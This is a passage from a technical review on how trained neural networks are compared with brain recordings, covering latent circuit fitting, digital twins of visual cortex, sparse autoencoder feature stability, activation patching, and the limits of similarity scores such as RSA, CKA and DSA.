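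Analysing the recordings without a task-trained network leads to the same ambiguity. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear dynamical models to the monkeys' prefrontal responses and found that two mechanisms performed equally well. Context either changed the recurrent dynamics, which briefly amplified the inputs, or slightly changed the inputs themselves. Such small input changes could arise in sensory areas, so the 2013 data rule out less than the original comparison suggested. Researchers still dispute whether irrelevant information is partly filtered out before it reaches prefrontal cortex.

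The straight choice direction is also an approximation. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found an early phase of linear accumulation in prefrontal cortex, followed by a phase in which activity rotates. A line-attractor analysis covers only the first phase. The rats' activity also curved away from the line after the tones ended.

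### Fitting a small circuit to the activity

Fixed points describe how activity moves, but not which connections make it move that way. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, addressed this by fitting a small circuit to the activity of a large population. With $y$ for the activity of the $N$ recorded units and $x$ for that of a few circuit nodes, their model is

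$$y=Qx,\qquad \dot{x}=-x+f(w_{\text{rec}}x+w_{\text{in}}u),\qquad z=w_{\text{out}}x.$$

The matrix $Q$ assigns each node a pattern of activity across the population, $f$ blocks negative values, and $z$ is the behavioural output. The fit has to reproduce both the activity and the behaviour. If it is exact and the large network has connections $W_{\text{rec}}$, the two sets of connections should satisfy, under some further assumptions,

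$$Q^\top W_{\text{rec}}Q=w_{\text{rec}}.$$

The fitting procedure does not use $W_{\text{rec}}$, so the fitted connections can be checked against it. Langdon and Engel trained a network of 50 units on the motion and colour task and fitted a circuit with eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The circuit explained 96% of the variance in held-out activity, and its connections correlated at 0.89 with those calculated from the real weights. In the circuit, the context nodes inhibit the sensory nodes that are irrelevant at the time. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made the circuit's choices depend on colour when it should have ignored it. Adding the corresponding multiple of $q_iq_j^\top$ to the 50-unit network's weights, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$, had a similar effect.

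Langdon and Engel then fitted the same model to Mante and colleagues' recordings. The inferred connections again inhibited the irrelevant nodes, whose activity was suppressed. This contradicts the earlier finding that irrelevant motion and colour signals remain nearly as strong as relevant ones. Setting the model's recurrent connections to zero, so that its nodes no longer influenced one another, removed most of the suppression.

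The same population can contain both signals. In the trained network, a linear decoder found a direction that represented motion equally strongly in both contexts. Driving the network along that direction barely changed its choices, while driving it equally hard along the circuit's motion direction did change them. The decoder had thus found a signal that the network barely used for its choices, which is a common weakness of probes.

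The evidence from the monkeys is indirect. The irrelevant signals were suppressed less on trials where the monkey made a mistake, as the mechanism predicts. But the directions the circuit model identified accounted for only 11% and 7% of the variance in the two monkeys' prefrontal activity. A control with shuffled recordings showed that the inferred connections depend on the neural data and not only on the task. The control could not test whether eight nodes named after the task's variables are the right components for a model of a prefrontal circuit.

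Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector like Mante's in their networks, and regard it as a local description of the same inhibition. The choice of linearisation may explain part of the apparent conflict. A context node that silences a sensory node blocks the input at that node, which would count as a change in input if the network is linearised in firing rates, but as a change in dynamics if it is linearised in $x$. This choice probably doesn't explain the whole conflict, since most of the networks that Pagan and colleagues trained were close to the solution in which the selection vector changes, even when described by firing rates.

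### How much trained networks vary

All these comparisons depend on how typical the chosen network is. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including one modelled on the motion and colour task. They varied the unit type, nonlinearity, number of units and penalty on large weights, and used 30 random starting points for each combination.

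The shape of the activity differed systematically with the type of unit and the nonlinearity. By one common similarity measure, a trained and an untrained network with the same nonlinearity could resemble each other more than two trained networks with different nonlinearities. The arrangement of fixed points varied much less, and on the memory task of Sussillo and Barak it was very similar across all types of network. On the integration task, all types formed approximate line attractors. The simplest networks held the total along a single slow direction, while the gated networks, whose units control how fast they update, spread it over several.

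This supports drawing conclusions from fixed points more than from the detailed shape of trajectories, but the comparison is biased towards agreement. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, under 10% of the total, because their measure required equal numbers. Solutions vary more on other tasks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fall into a handful of classes. The activity evoked by the training stimuli only partly predicts a network's class.

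Langdon and Engel measured how much connections varied across trained networks. They trained 200 networks on the motion and colour task and fitted 100 small circuits to each. The connections in the ten best fits to one network had a correlation of 0.98, so the variation came mainly from the networks rather than the fitting. The networks formed three clusters, one symmetric and the others favouring one side's stimuli. All three inhibited irrelevant signals, so the differences here affected the details of the mechanism more than its principle.

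As with the flyvis ensemble, the networks may agree only because they share a bias. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests this by training networks one after another and penalising each for activity that resembles that of its predecessors. The resulting networks lack fixed-point attractors and slow regions. They hold information in activity patterns that keep changing, so fixed-point analysis would poorly explain how they remember. They sometimes perform better than ordinary networks in difficult conditions they weren't trained on.

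*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measures how networks trained on the same task vary, separately in behaviour, neural dynamics and weights, using 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) gives a practical reason to train networks repeatedly. Several internal structures solved its task, and only some features largely recurred from run to run, such as a relatively independent group of units behind the slow theta rhythm.

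### What narrows the solutions

Constraints that real neurons face might select among the possible solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a minimal memory task in which a linear network receives a pulse and has to reproduce its size after a delay $\tau$. They looked for the network that solves the task at the lowest cost,

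$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^\infty \lvert x(t)\rvert^2\,dt\right]+\lambda\left(\lVert W\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2\right),$$

where the first term is the total activity and the second is the size of the recurrent weights $W$ and input weights $b$.

When $\lambda$ is large, weights are heavily penalized and the best solution is a single persistent pattern. For delays longer than about one time constant, that pattern is effectively a line attractor. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the penalty is mostly on activity, and the network does better with something like a feedforward chain, which keeps the signal small and amplifies it just before it is needed. The activity penalty can't fall below $\tau/N$, and a long chain comes within a constant factor of this limit, so doubling the number of neurons roughly halves the activity that the task requires.

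Ordinary training from small initial weights leads to the first kind of solution. Fitting a small model to partial recordings can produce a false line attractor, as the tests on simulated integrators showed, and training on a task also favours line attractors. Finding one by both methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

Each stage of the chain amplifies noise, so a circuit that must be reliable cannot simply minimise activity. Qian and Pehlevan found that combining robustness to noise with a moderate reduction in activity best reproduced recordings from a premotor area of the mouse during a memory task. In that area, activity patterns that account for little of the variance influence behaviour disproportionately, so comparing only the largest trajectories in the network and the animal would mostly miss these patterns.

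## Networks trained on recordings from cortex and the features found inside them

A network trained on an animal's task may not solve it the way the animal does. Researchers can instead train networks on neural recordings, and some networks fitted to recordings from cortex now cover tens of thousands of neurons. Unlike the units of flyvis, the internal units of these networks do not represent identified cells, and researchers do not match them one by one to real neurons, as the Stanford group did for the retina.

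What such units can reveal about the brain depends partly on whether the network is an encoding model or a decoder. An encoding model predicts the activity of neurons from a stimulus, so its internal steps might resemble steps in the visual system. A decoder predicts the stimulus or the animal's behaviour from recorded activity, and the brain need not perform any of the steps it uses to do so.

### One core shared by many mice

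Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an encoding model of mouse visual cortex on calcium imaging of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. One part of the network estimates the mouse's view of the screen from eye tracking, and another turns running and pupil size into a signal of the animal's state. Both feed a large core of convolutional and recurrent layers shared by all the mice. A readout assigns each neuron a position in the visual field and 512 weights, and predicts its response from the weighted sum of the core's outputs at that position.

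To test whether the core generalized, Wang and colleagues froze it and fitted only the rest of the network to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of video per mouse, the median score passed 0.65, on a scale where 1 is the best that the neurons' variability allows. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The models also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other stimuli absent from training.

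They then measured orientation tuning in about 30,000 neurons from three mice and repeated the measurement on the model. Among the 11% of neurons most selective in the model, the preferred orientations in the model and the mice differed by a median of 4°. With a looser cut-off that included 43% of neurons, the difference was 7°.

The readout weights also carry information about anatomy. In a mouse whose cortex had been reconstructed with an electron microscope, a classifier used them to assign neurons to 11 types defined by shape, with 32% accuracy against 9% by chance. The types lie at different depths, and depth affects image quality, so the classifier might have been detecting depth. But adding the weights to a classifier that already used depth improved its predictions. The anatomical labels came from the tissue and played no part in training the model, so this is a claim about the brain.

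Other parameters are harder to interpret. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that the readout positions tend to lie closer to the middle of the monitor than receptive-field centres measured in the animal. The cause may be a bias in the network's architecture or a flaw in the classical measurement, which assumes that neurons respond linearly. When the researchers measured the model neurons' centres with the classical method, the results closely matched the animal's. A model can therefore respond as a neuron does even if its parameters do not match the biological properties they appear to represent.

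### Stimuli designed on the model

A network that accurately predicts neurons' responses to ordinary videos may still be wrong about unusual images. An optimiser searching for the image that most excites a neuron may therefore find one whose high predicted response is due to the network's errors. The standard check is an "inception loop", in which researchers use the network to design stimuli and then show them to the same neurons.

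Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used this method to find out how much an image can change before a neuron stops responding strongly. On the first day they recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) while mice viewed 5,100 natural images. Overnight they trained convolutional networks on the responses. For each neuron, they then computed the most exciting image, along with 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the model's predicted response to at least 85% of its response to the most exciting image.

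On the second day they showed these images to the mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75% of the response to the best image, below the 85% the model predicted. In a subset of these neurons, images altered in random directions evoked only 55% as much activity as the varied images, although the randomly altered images were closer to the best image pixel by pixel. The model had thus correctly identified particular changes that the neurons tolerate.

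For many neurons, the varied images had one part that stayed fixed and another that showed different pieces of the same texture. Ding and colleagues drew two competing hypotheses from this observation and built images based on each. Images with texture across the whole receptive field evoked 31% of the response to the varied images, while images that combined a fixed part with a texture part evoked 86%. Either hypothesis could have failed this test, so the result is much stronger evidence than a good fit to held-out data.

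Ding and colleagues also suggest that these cells help the mouse find the edges of objects, where fine and coarse patterns meet, but this is less certain because they tested the cells' preference for such edges only on the model. The loop also doesn't show how the cortex produces the tolerance, since any network with the same responses would have passed the same test. The researchers looked for evidence about the circuit by combining the tolerance computed from a digital twin with a map of synapses. In the upper layers of V1, neurons tended to be more tolerant than the neurons that send them input, which suggests that the cortex builds up tolerance in stages.

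### Monkey neurons described in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to replace a digital twin's opaque description of a neuron with a sentence or two. They studied 438 macaque neurons from V1 and 205 from V4, a later visual area. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and kept the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted responses. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned these images and summarised what the captions had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the summary, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

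In V4, pictures made from a description of what excites a neuron drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, while random photographs did so for about 10%. Pictures made from a description of what suppresses a neuron pushed 97.6% below the 5th percentile. In V1, descriptions of what excites a neuron worked about as well, but descriptions of what suppresses it succeeded for only 56% of neurons, perhaps because the fine patterns involved are hard to describe in words.

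The twin both chose the photographs and judged the new pictures. If it wrongly predicted that a neuron prefers red curves, a description that mentioned red curves would still pass. The percentages therefore measure how well the descriptions summarise the twin, and a claim about the monkey's neurons would require showing the pictures to the monkey. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) names the same dependence on digital twins as its main limitation. It justifies using the twins partly by citing earlier successes with designed stimuli and agreement between different models. As with the flyvis ensemble, that agreement is weaker evidence if the models learned from the same recordings.

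### Equal predictions from different internals

Inception loops do not test a model's internal representations. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight digital twins of V1 on the same recordings from three freely moving mice. The twins differed only in the network that processes each video frame. Lima and colleagues then froze the twins and trained linear probes to read simple visual properties from their internal activity.

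Probes tended to perform better on twins that predicted neural activity better. Across the eight twins, the correlation between prediction score and probe performance was 0.88 for detecting a faint target and 0.79 for identifying the orientation of stripes. But for two twins with nearly equal prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, probes identified orientation correctly 77.6% of the time from one and 61.4% from the other, where chance was 12.5%. Probes on the same two twins detected the faint target almost equally well.

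Lima and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the twins' internal activity used. They ranked the dimensions by variance and fitted a power law, $k^{-\alpha}$, to the variance of the $k$-th dimension. With $\alpha=1$, roughly the value reported for mouse V1, the 100th dimension has a tenth of the variance of the 10th, and with $\alpha=2$ it has a hundredth. All eight twins concentrated their activity in fewer dimensions than V1 does, though the twins that predicted better were closer to V1.

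Eight related architectures are too few to establish a general rule, but one pair is enough to show that a twin's prediction score does not determine its internal representations. A probe result from a single twin is therefore weak evidence about the cortex. Ding and colleagues reduced this problem for their images by repeating the design process with a different architecture, which produced similar images for the same neurons.

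### Sparse features in a decoder trained on 256 mice

Probes can find only properties that a researcher thought to test. Sparse autoencoders extract features without a list of properties to look for, but researchers then have to establish what each feature means. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features by strength, from the claim that the activity contains a feature to the claim that the feature explains the network's computation. Supporting the strongest claim requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. The paper cites work in which autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, so one good score is weak evidence for an autoencoder's features.

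In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) studied POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium recordings from 256 mice to predict, among other things, which moving stripes a mouse saw. They trained an autoencoder to rewrite the 64 numbers in POYO+'s last internal layer as 192 features, with at most 20 active at a time.

Freeman and colleagues first tested whether the features preserved the information in the original activity. The features reconstructed that activity with an $R^2$ of 0.885. When the reconstructed activity was passed on to the output, accuracy at identifying the stripes' direction fell from about 45% to just above 40%, with chance at 12.5%.

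Each feature was interpreted by mapping its activity across the 40 combinations of direction and speed. A typical feature was active for 40% of the combinations, compared with 90% for an original unit, so the features were more selective but still broad. The maps used the combinations that POYO+ predicted, which were often wrong, instead of those the mouse saw. A feature that appears tuned to rightward motion is therefore one that is active when POYO+ predicts rightward motion.

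Ablation was the next test. Removing the features associated with one direction mainly impaired decoding of that direction, in 12 separately trained autoencoders. The design makes this result likely, however, because only a linear layer separates the features from the output. If feature $i$ has activity $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the output layer has weights $C$, removing the feature changes the output by exactly

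$$-z_i\,C d_i.$$

A researcher could calculate this from the weights without an experiment. The ablation confirms that the decoder uses the features but shows little about how the earlier layers compute them.

Some features also indicated which type of inhibitory cell the recording came from, although nobody had trained POYO+ to identify cell types. Removing the features linked to one type, Sst cells, lowered a classifier's accuracy for those cells from 0.73 to 0.56 and did not affect its accuracy for another type, Vip cells. Freeman and colleagues also found that features linked to Vip cells had more negative weights in a classifier for direction, and related this to the fact that many stimuli suppress real Vip cells. This comparison comes closest to a claim about the brain, but a negative weight only means that a feature counts against a direction, so establishing inhibition would require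 recordings from the cells themselves.

### Features that change between training runs

A feature might also be an accident of the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on language models with the same data in the same order and varied only those weights. They paired the features that best matched between two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B and 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Some unshared features still had clear interpretations, so an interpretable feature is not necessarily reproducible.

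Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a network's activity but does not list the features the network really uses. This objection applies to Freeman and colleagues, whose autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose found this design especially sensitive to the starting weights. But they also found that features learned from different starting weights overlap more in smaller autoencoders, and one with 192 features is very small.

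Two autoencoders can learn different features that describe the same activity equally well. Suppose a network's activity lies in a plane, and one autoencoder learns three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Any point in the plane is a sum of non-negative amounts of two neighbouring directions. A second autoencoder that learns 60°, 180° and 300° can rebuild every point equally well. The closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so the autoencoders share no features by the 0.7 rule, even though their features span the same plane.

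In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but the space they spanned together was nearly the same from run to run.

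Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data from 80 features in general position and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Unstable features can therefore come from real structure that has no preferred set of directions, though this doesn't prove that all of them do.

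The reply is weaker than it may seem. In GPT-2, the unstable features span about 60% as many effective dimensions as the full activity space, so agreement on the space they span rules out little. A more useful finding is that removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Measuring stability also revealed a problem that could not be seen from the features' descriptions. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced features with convincing automatic explanations, but few of those features recurred.

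For a network trained on brain recordings, researchers can report the features that recur across retrained autoencoders and treat the rest as a shared space. For example, the direction of moving stripes is a circular variable, and features could divide the circle at any set of angles, so eight features at eight angles would not be evidence that the cortex has eight channels. Freeman and colleagues found that the contrast between Vip and Sst features held across eight autoencoders, but this does not show that any single feature recurs. Retraining the autoencoder also leaves the transformer unchanged, and a new transformer trained on the same mice might arrange its activity differently.

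### Patching a decoder of speech

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) applies activation patching to a decoder that turns recordings from electrodes inside one person's brain into speech sounds. The person spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or imagined saying them. The decoder's output correlated with the target sound at 0.75 for spoken, 0.73 for imagined and 0.57 for mouthed speech.

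Replacing a whole layer's activity during imagined speech with its activity during spoken speech raised the correlation to 0.95. The reverse replacement lowered it to 0.18. The researchers conclude that the differences between the kinds of speech come mainly from how the decoder organises information, not from the quality of the brain signal.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion. Once a whole layer has been replaced, the output depends only on the new activity,

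$$\tilde{y}=f_{\text{later layers}}(z_{\text{spoken}}),$$

and the recording of imagined speech no longer has any influence. The patch also brings in whatever extra information the brain signal contained when the person spoke aloud. The result should simply equal the decoder's output for spoken speech. That output scored only 0.75 in the ordinary test, so the two figures probably come from different test conditions.

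Partial patches are more informative. Maghsoudi and Mishra kept the spoken-speech activity in 16 of the first layer's 64 channels and replaced the rest with activity from a random sentence. The correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.56 when they kept 16 random channels, so the chosen channels carry more of the useful information. Still, 0.67 is below the 0.73 for imagined speech without any patch. In the reverse direction, the chosen channels did no better than random ones. These findings apply to one decoder and do not locate a process for imagined speech in the brain.

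### Sparse features compared with brain scans

Autoencoder features can also come from networks not trained on brain data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the layers of six image networks and compared the autoencoders' features with functional MRI scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. They matched each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan, to the feature whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's response.

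The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average over voxels was about 0.24, or roughly 6% of the variance in a voxel's response. As with the retina matches, picking the best candidate inflates the score, but with 9,000 photographs the best of a million unrelated features would reach only about 0.05. The matches also made sense anatomically, since features matched to a face-selective region responded to faces and those matched to a scene-selective region responded to scenes.

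This comparison shows only that a feature and a voxel vary together. Photographs of faces also tend to contain hair, skin and bodies, so a feature that responds to any of these could vary with a voxel in a face region. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could follow Ding and colleagues and design images that activate one candidate feature without the others, then scan the same people again.

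## Scores of similarity between network and brain

Most comparisons between network and animal so far have produced a number, such as the correlation between a model unit and an interneuron or the match between a sparse feature and a voxel. Every such score leaves out some differences between the two systems. For example, the order in which an experimenter lists the neurons should never affect a score, because that order is arbitrary. Researchers disagree about whether a score should also leave out differences in how strongly units respond, or in how the same information is spread across them, and this choice can change which of two networks looks more like the brain.

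### Four scores for responses to the same stimuli

Suppose the network and the animal receive the same stimuli. Let $X$ be a table of the network's responses, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the recorded neurons. We subtract the mean from each column and write $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

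The most common score is linear predictivity. Researchers predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's units, with the weights

$$\hat B=\arg\min_B\ \lVert Y-XB\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert B\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. They then correlate the predictions with the neuron's responses to stimuli left out of the fit. Finally, they correct for the noise ceiling. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, split the trials into halves and compute

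$$r=\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\hat y_1,\,y_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{corr}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\;\mathrm{corr}(y_1,y_2)}},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are a neuron's average responses in the two halves, and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are predictions from maps fitted to each half. If the raw correlation is 0.54, the predictions correlate at 0.81 and the responses at 0.64, the corrected score is $0.54/\sqrt{0.81\times0.64}=0.75$. Feather and colleagues also raise the two reliabilities in the denominator to the values that all the trials together would give. The numerator still uses half the trials, so this makes the score somewhat too low.

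Apart from the effect of the regression penalty, linear predictivity does not change under any invertible linear change to the network's activity, such as stretching one unit's responses or mixing several units. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* adds that the score is asymmetric. A network may predict the recordings well while the recordings predict the network poorly, so a high score does not mean the two are similar.

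Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting. Researchers measure how far apart each system's responses to every pair of stimuli are, then correlate the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(d^X_{ij},\,d^Y_{ij}\big)\quad\text{over all pairs of stimuli } i<j.$$

With Euclidean distances, the RSA score stays the same when the activity is rotated, reflected, shifted by a constant, or rescaled equally across all units. Rescaling a single unit can change the score.

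Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how similar pairs of stimuli are in each system. Its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

and it ignores the same transformations as RSA. According to The Transmitter, the two are formally equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centring step.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing artificial networks. They proved that a score that ignores every invertible linear change in activity can't distinguish between networks with at least as many independent units as there are stimuli. They also found that networks trained from different random weights tend to agree in their largest patterns of activity, so a score should keep information about the relative size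 of patterns.

The fourth score matches individual units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe the version for two systems of equal size,

$$d(X,Y)=\min_P\lVert X-YP\rVert,$$

where $P$ may only reorder the columns of $Y$. If $P$ may be any rotation or reflection, the result is the Procrustes distance, which ignores how the activity is divided among units. One-to-one matching ignores only the order of the units, so it tests whether the tuning of single cells recurs.

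Two systems rarely have the same number of units, so Khosla and Williams's soft matching divides each unit's weight among several partners. The weights for each unit sum to $1/N_x$ in the first system and $1/N_y$ in the second, and the score is the largest achievable weighted average of correlations. Including every unit is important because if each unit were matched only to its best partner, as in the interneuron comparison in the retina, a large network would look similar to almost everything. For example, if two networks of the same size have entirely uncorrelated units, and a third contains a copy of every unit in both, best-partner matching gives each small network a perfect score against the large one. Soft matching gives each a score of only 0.5.

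### One brain and three candidate networks

Similarity scores can differ widely for the same network and brain. In a small example, two neurons respond to three stimuli with (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the first candidate network responds with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A linear map that multiplies the first unit by 10 predicts the neurons' responses perfectly. But the pairwise distances between stimuli are 1.41, 1 and 1 in the network and 10.05, 10 and 1 in the brain, and these two lists correlate at only 0.50.

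The second candidate is the same network with its activity rotated by 45°, so each unit mixes the two original signals. The third has a single unit that responds only to the first stimulus.

| Candidate network | Linear prediction (average correlation over neurons) | RSA | CKA | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, as above | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The same activity, rotated by 45° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
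| First unit only | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

RSA and CKA favour the third network, which can't distinguish the second stimulus from the third, because the first neuron's strong response dominates the distances between brain responses. This is reasonable if large signals matter most, but the mouse premotor recordings described earlier suggest that small ones can matter too. The perfect scores for linear prediction in the table mean little, because a regression with two units and a constant can fit any responses to three stimuli. Real studies need many more stimuli and must test predictions on stimuli left out of the fit.

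### Comparing how activity changes over time

None of these four scores compares the rules that govern how activity changes over time. Activity in two recurrent networks can follow similar paths under different rules, as in the engineered networks of Pagan and colleagues, or differently shaped paths under equivalent rules. Finding fixed points reveals the rules but requires the network's equations. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, compares the rules using only recordings of activity.

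The procedure starts by combining the activity at each moment with copies of the activity at several earlier moments. Singular value decomposition then reduces this long list to $r$ coordinates, $v(t)$, each rescaled to the same variance. A regression finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next step,

$$v(t+\Delta t)\approx A\,v(t).$$

A linear rule can describe a nonlinear system because the delayed copies supply extra variables. In theory, any such system becomes exactly linear when described by enough functions of its state, though that may take infinitely many. Finally, DSA compares the two fitted matrices,

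$$d(A_x,A_y)=\min_{C}\ \lVert A_x-C A_y C^{-1}\rVert,$$

where $C$ may be any rotation or reflection. For example, if one system has two patterns that keep 90% and 50% of their activity at each step, a rotated version of that system is at distance 0. A system in which both patterns keep 90% is at distance 0.4. DSA therefore ignores rotations of the fitted coordinates and, because of the rescaling, largely ignores stretching too. Its aim is to ignore any change of shape that leaves the dynamics equivalent.

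Ostrow and colleagues tested whether dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) matches systems with the same dynamics and separates systems with different dynamics. They first trained 240 networks with several types of unit on the three-memory task of Sussillo and Barak, for which earlier work had found equivalent fixed points across types. The networks clustered by type of unit under the Procrustes distance, but nearly all the DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier could barely use them to tell the types apart. They then simulated systems with two stable states, a line attractor or a single stable state, and chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. DSA separated the three kinds almost perfectly, using the small random deviations on individual trials, which an experimenter would lose by keeping only trial averages.

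They also deformed a ring attractor, a circle of stable states like the one thought to track an animal's head direction. On a version of the score that runs from 0 to $\pi$, the distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 however much they bent the ring. It jumped to almost $\pi/2$ when the line of states closed into a ring.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that the last step of DSA searches over the wrong set of transformations. Two systems $f$ and $g$ are equivalent if a one-to-one relabelling $h$ of states turns one into the other, so that $h(f(x))=g(h(x))$ for every state $x$. Relabelling often changes the fitted matrix in a way that is not a rotation, so DSA can place equivalent systems far apart. A rotation can also perfectly align the fitted matrices of some systems that no relabelling connects.

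To demonstrate the first error, Godara and colleagues took ten versions of a one-variable equation, ranging from steady to chaotic, and made a smoothly warped copy of each. Every copy is equivalent to its original, so warping should not change the pattern of distances among the ten. Their alternative score, which searches only over relabellings of states, preserved the pattern, but DSA did not. However, they gave the alternative a family of warps that included the true one, which nobody would know for an animal. Results from one-variable equations are also weak evidence of how often DSA makes this error with neural recordings.

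Inputs are a more immediate problem in experiments. *InputDSA* points out that DSA does not account for inputs, so two similar circuits can look different if they receive different ones. This is a serious limitation for the prefrontal recordings described earlier, where the dispute is about whether context changes the inputs or the recurrent dynamics.

### Would a score identify the right network?

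Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the scores on a case where the correct answer was known. They replaced the brain with an artificial network, treated 3,000 of its units per layer as the recorded neurons, and asked whether linear predictivity and CKA would identify the matching architecture among six candidates. In most cases, the matching candidate had the same design and training images as the target but started from different random weights. There was no noise, and the candidates always included the matching architecture, so the conditions were much better than in any experiment on a real brain.

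For most layers, linear predictivity ranked the correct architecture first, but for several layers of three of the targets, a wrong architecture had the highest median score. One of these mistakes would have led to a false claim about the circuit, because the target ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, scored as most similar to CORnet-S, which has them. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study that made this kind of inference about real brains. It argued for recurrence in the primate visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted the responses of its neurons better.

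CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, but sometimes only narrowly. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used all the units in each layer instead of a sample of 3,000. That may help with brain imaging, which covers whole areas, but electrodes record a far smaller fraction of the neurons in an area than 3,000 units are of a layer.

Photographs and pictures of synthetic objects separated the right network from the wrong ones better than images of texture and noise did. This may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets.

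Neuroscientists more often ask whether the brain uses a general type of operation, such as convolution or attention, than whether it matches one exact network. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, which rely on attention, with three target networks that were not among the candidates. The two families' average CKA scores did not differ significantly at 15 layers, nor did their average linear predictivity at 10 layers. Individual networks from the two families overlapped at almost every layer, so a study with one or two candidates from each family could easily favour the wrong family.

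These results help explain why networks with very different architectures get similar scores on monkey data. When Han and colleagues scored many trained networks against recordings from macaque visual cortex, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.023 in areas V2, V4 and IT. Differences this small can't support a claim about architecture, because the scores sometimes fail to identify the correct model even when it is among the candidates.

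### Rankings that depend on the score

In 2024, Soni and colleagues, and separately Ahlert and colleagues, found that different measures rank the same models of the brain inconsistently. The table of three small networks above shows how that can happen without noise or error. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) presents a way to find out which properties of data raise a score. The method repeatedly adjusts artificial data to raise their score against real recordings, in this case from five experiments on monkeys. Researchers can then check which properties of the recordings the data have acquired. If a score can become high before the data contain the variables the animal uses, a high score is weak evidence that a network contains them.

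Flexible fitting adds to the problem. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that when researchers reweight networks' outputs to fit behavioural data, the best-fitting model may not be the right one. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the most predictive models contradicted key properties of the circuit they were supposed to represent.

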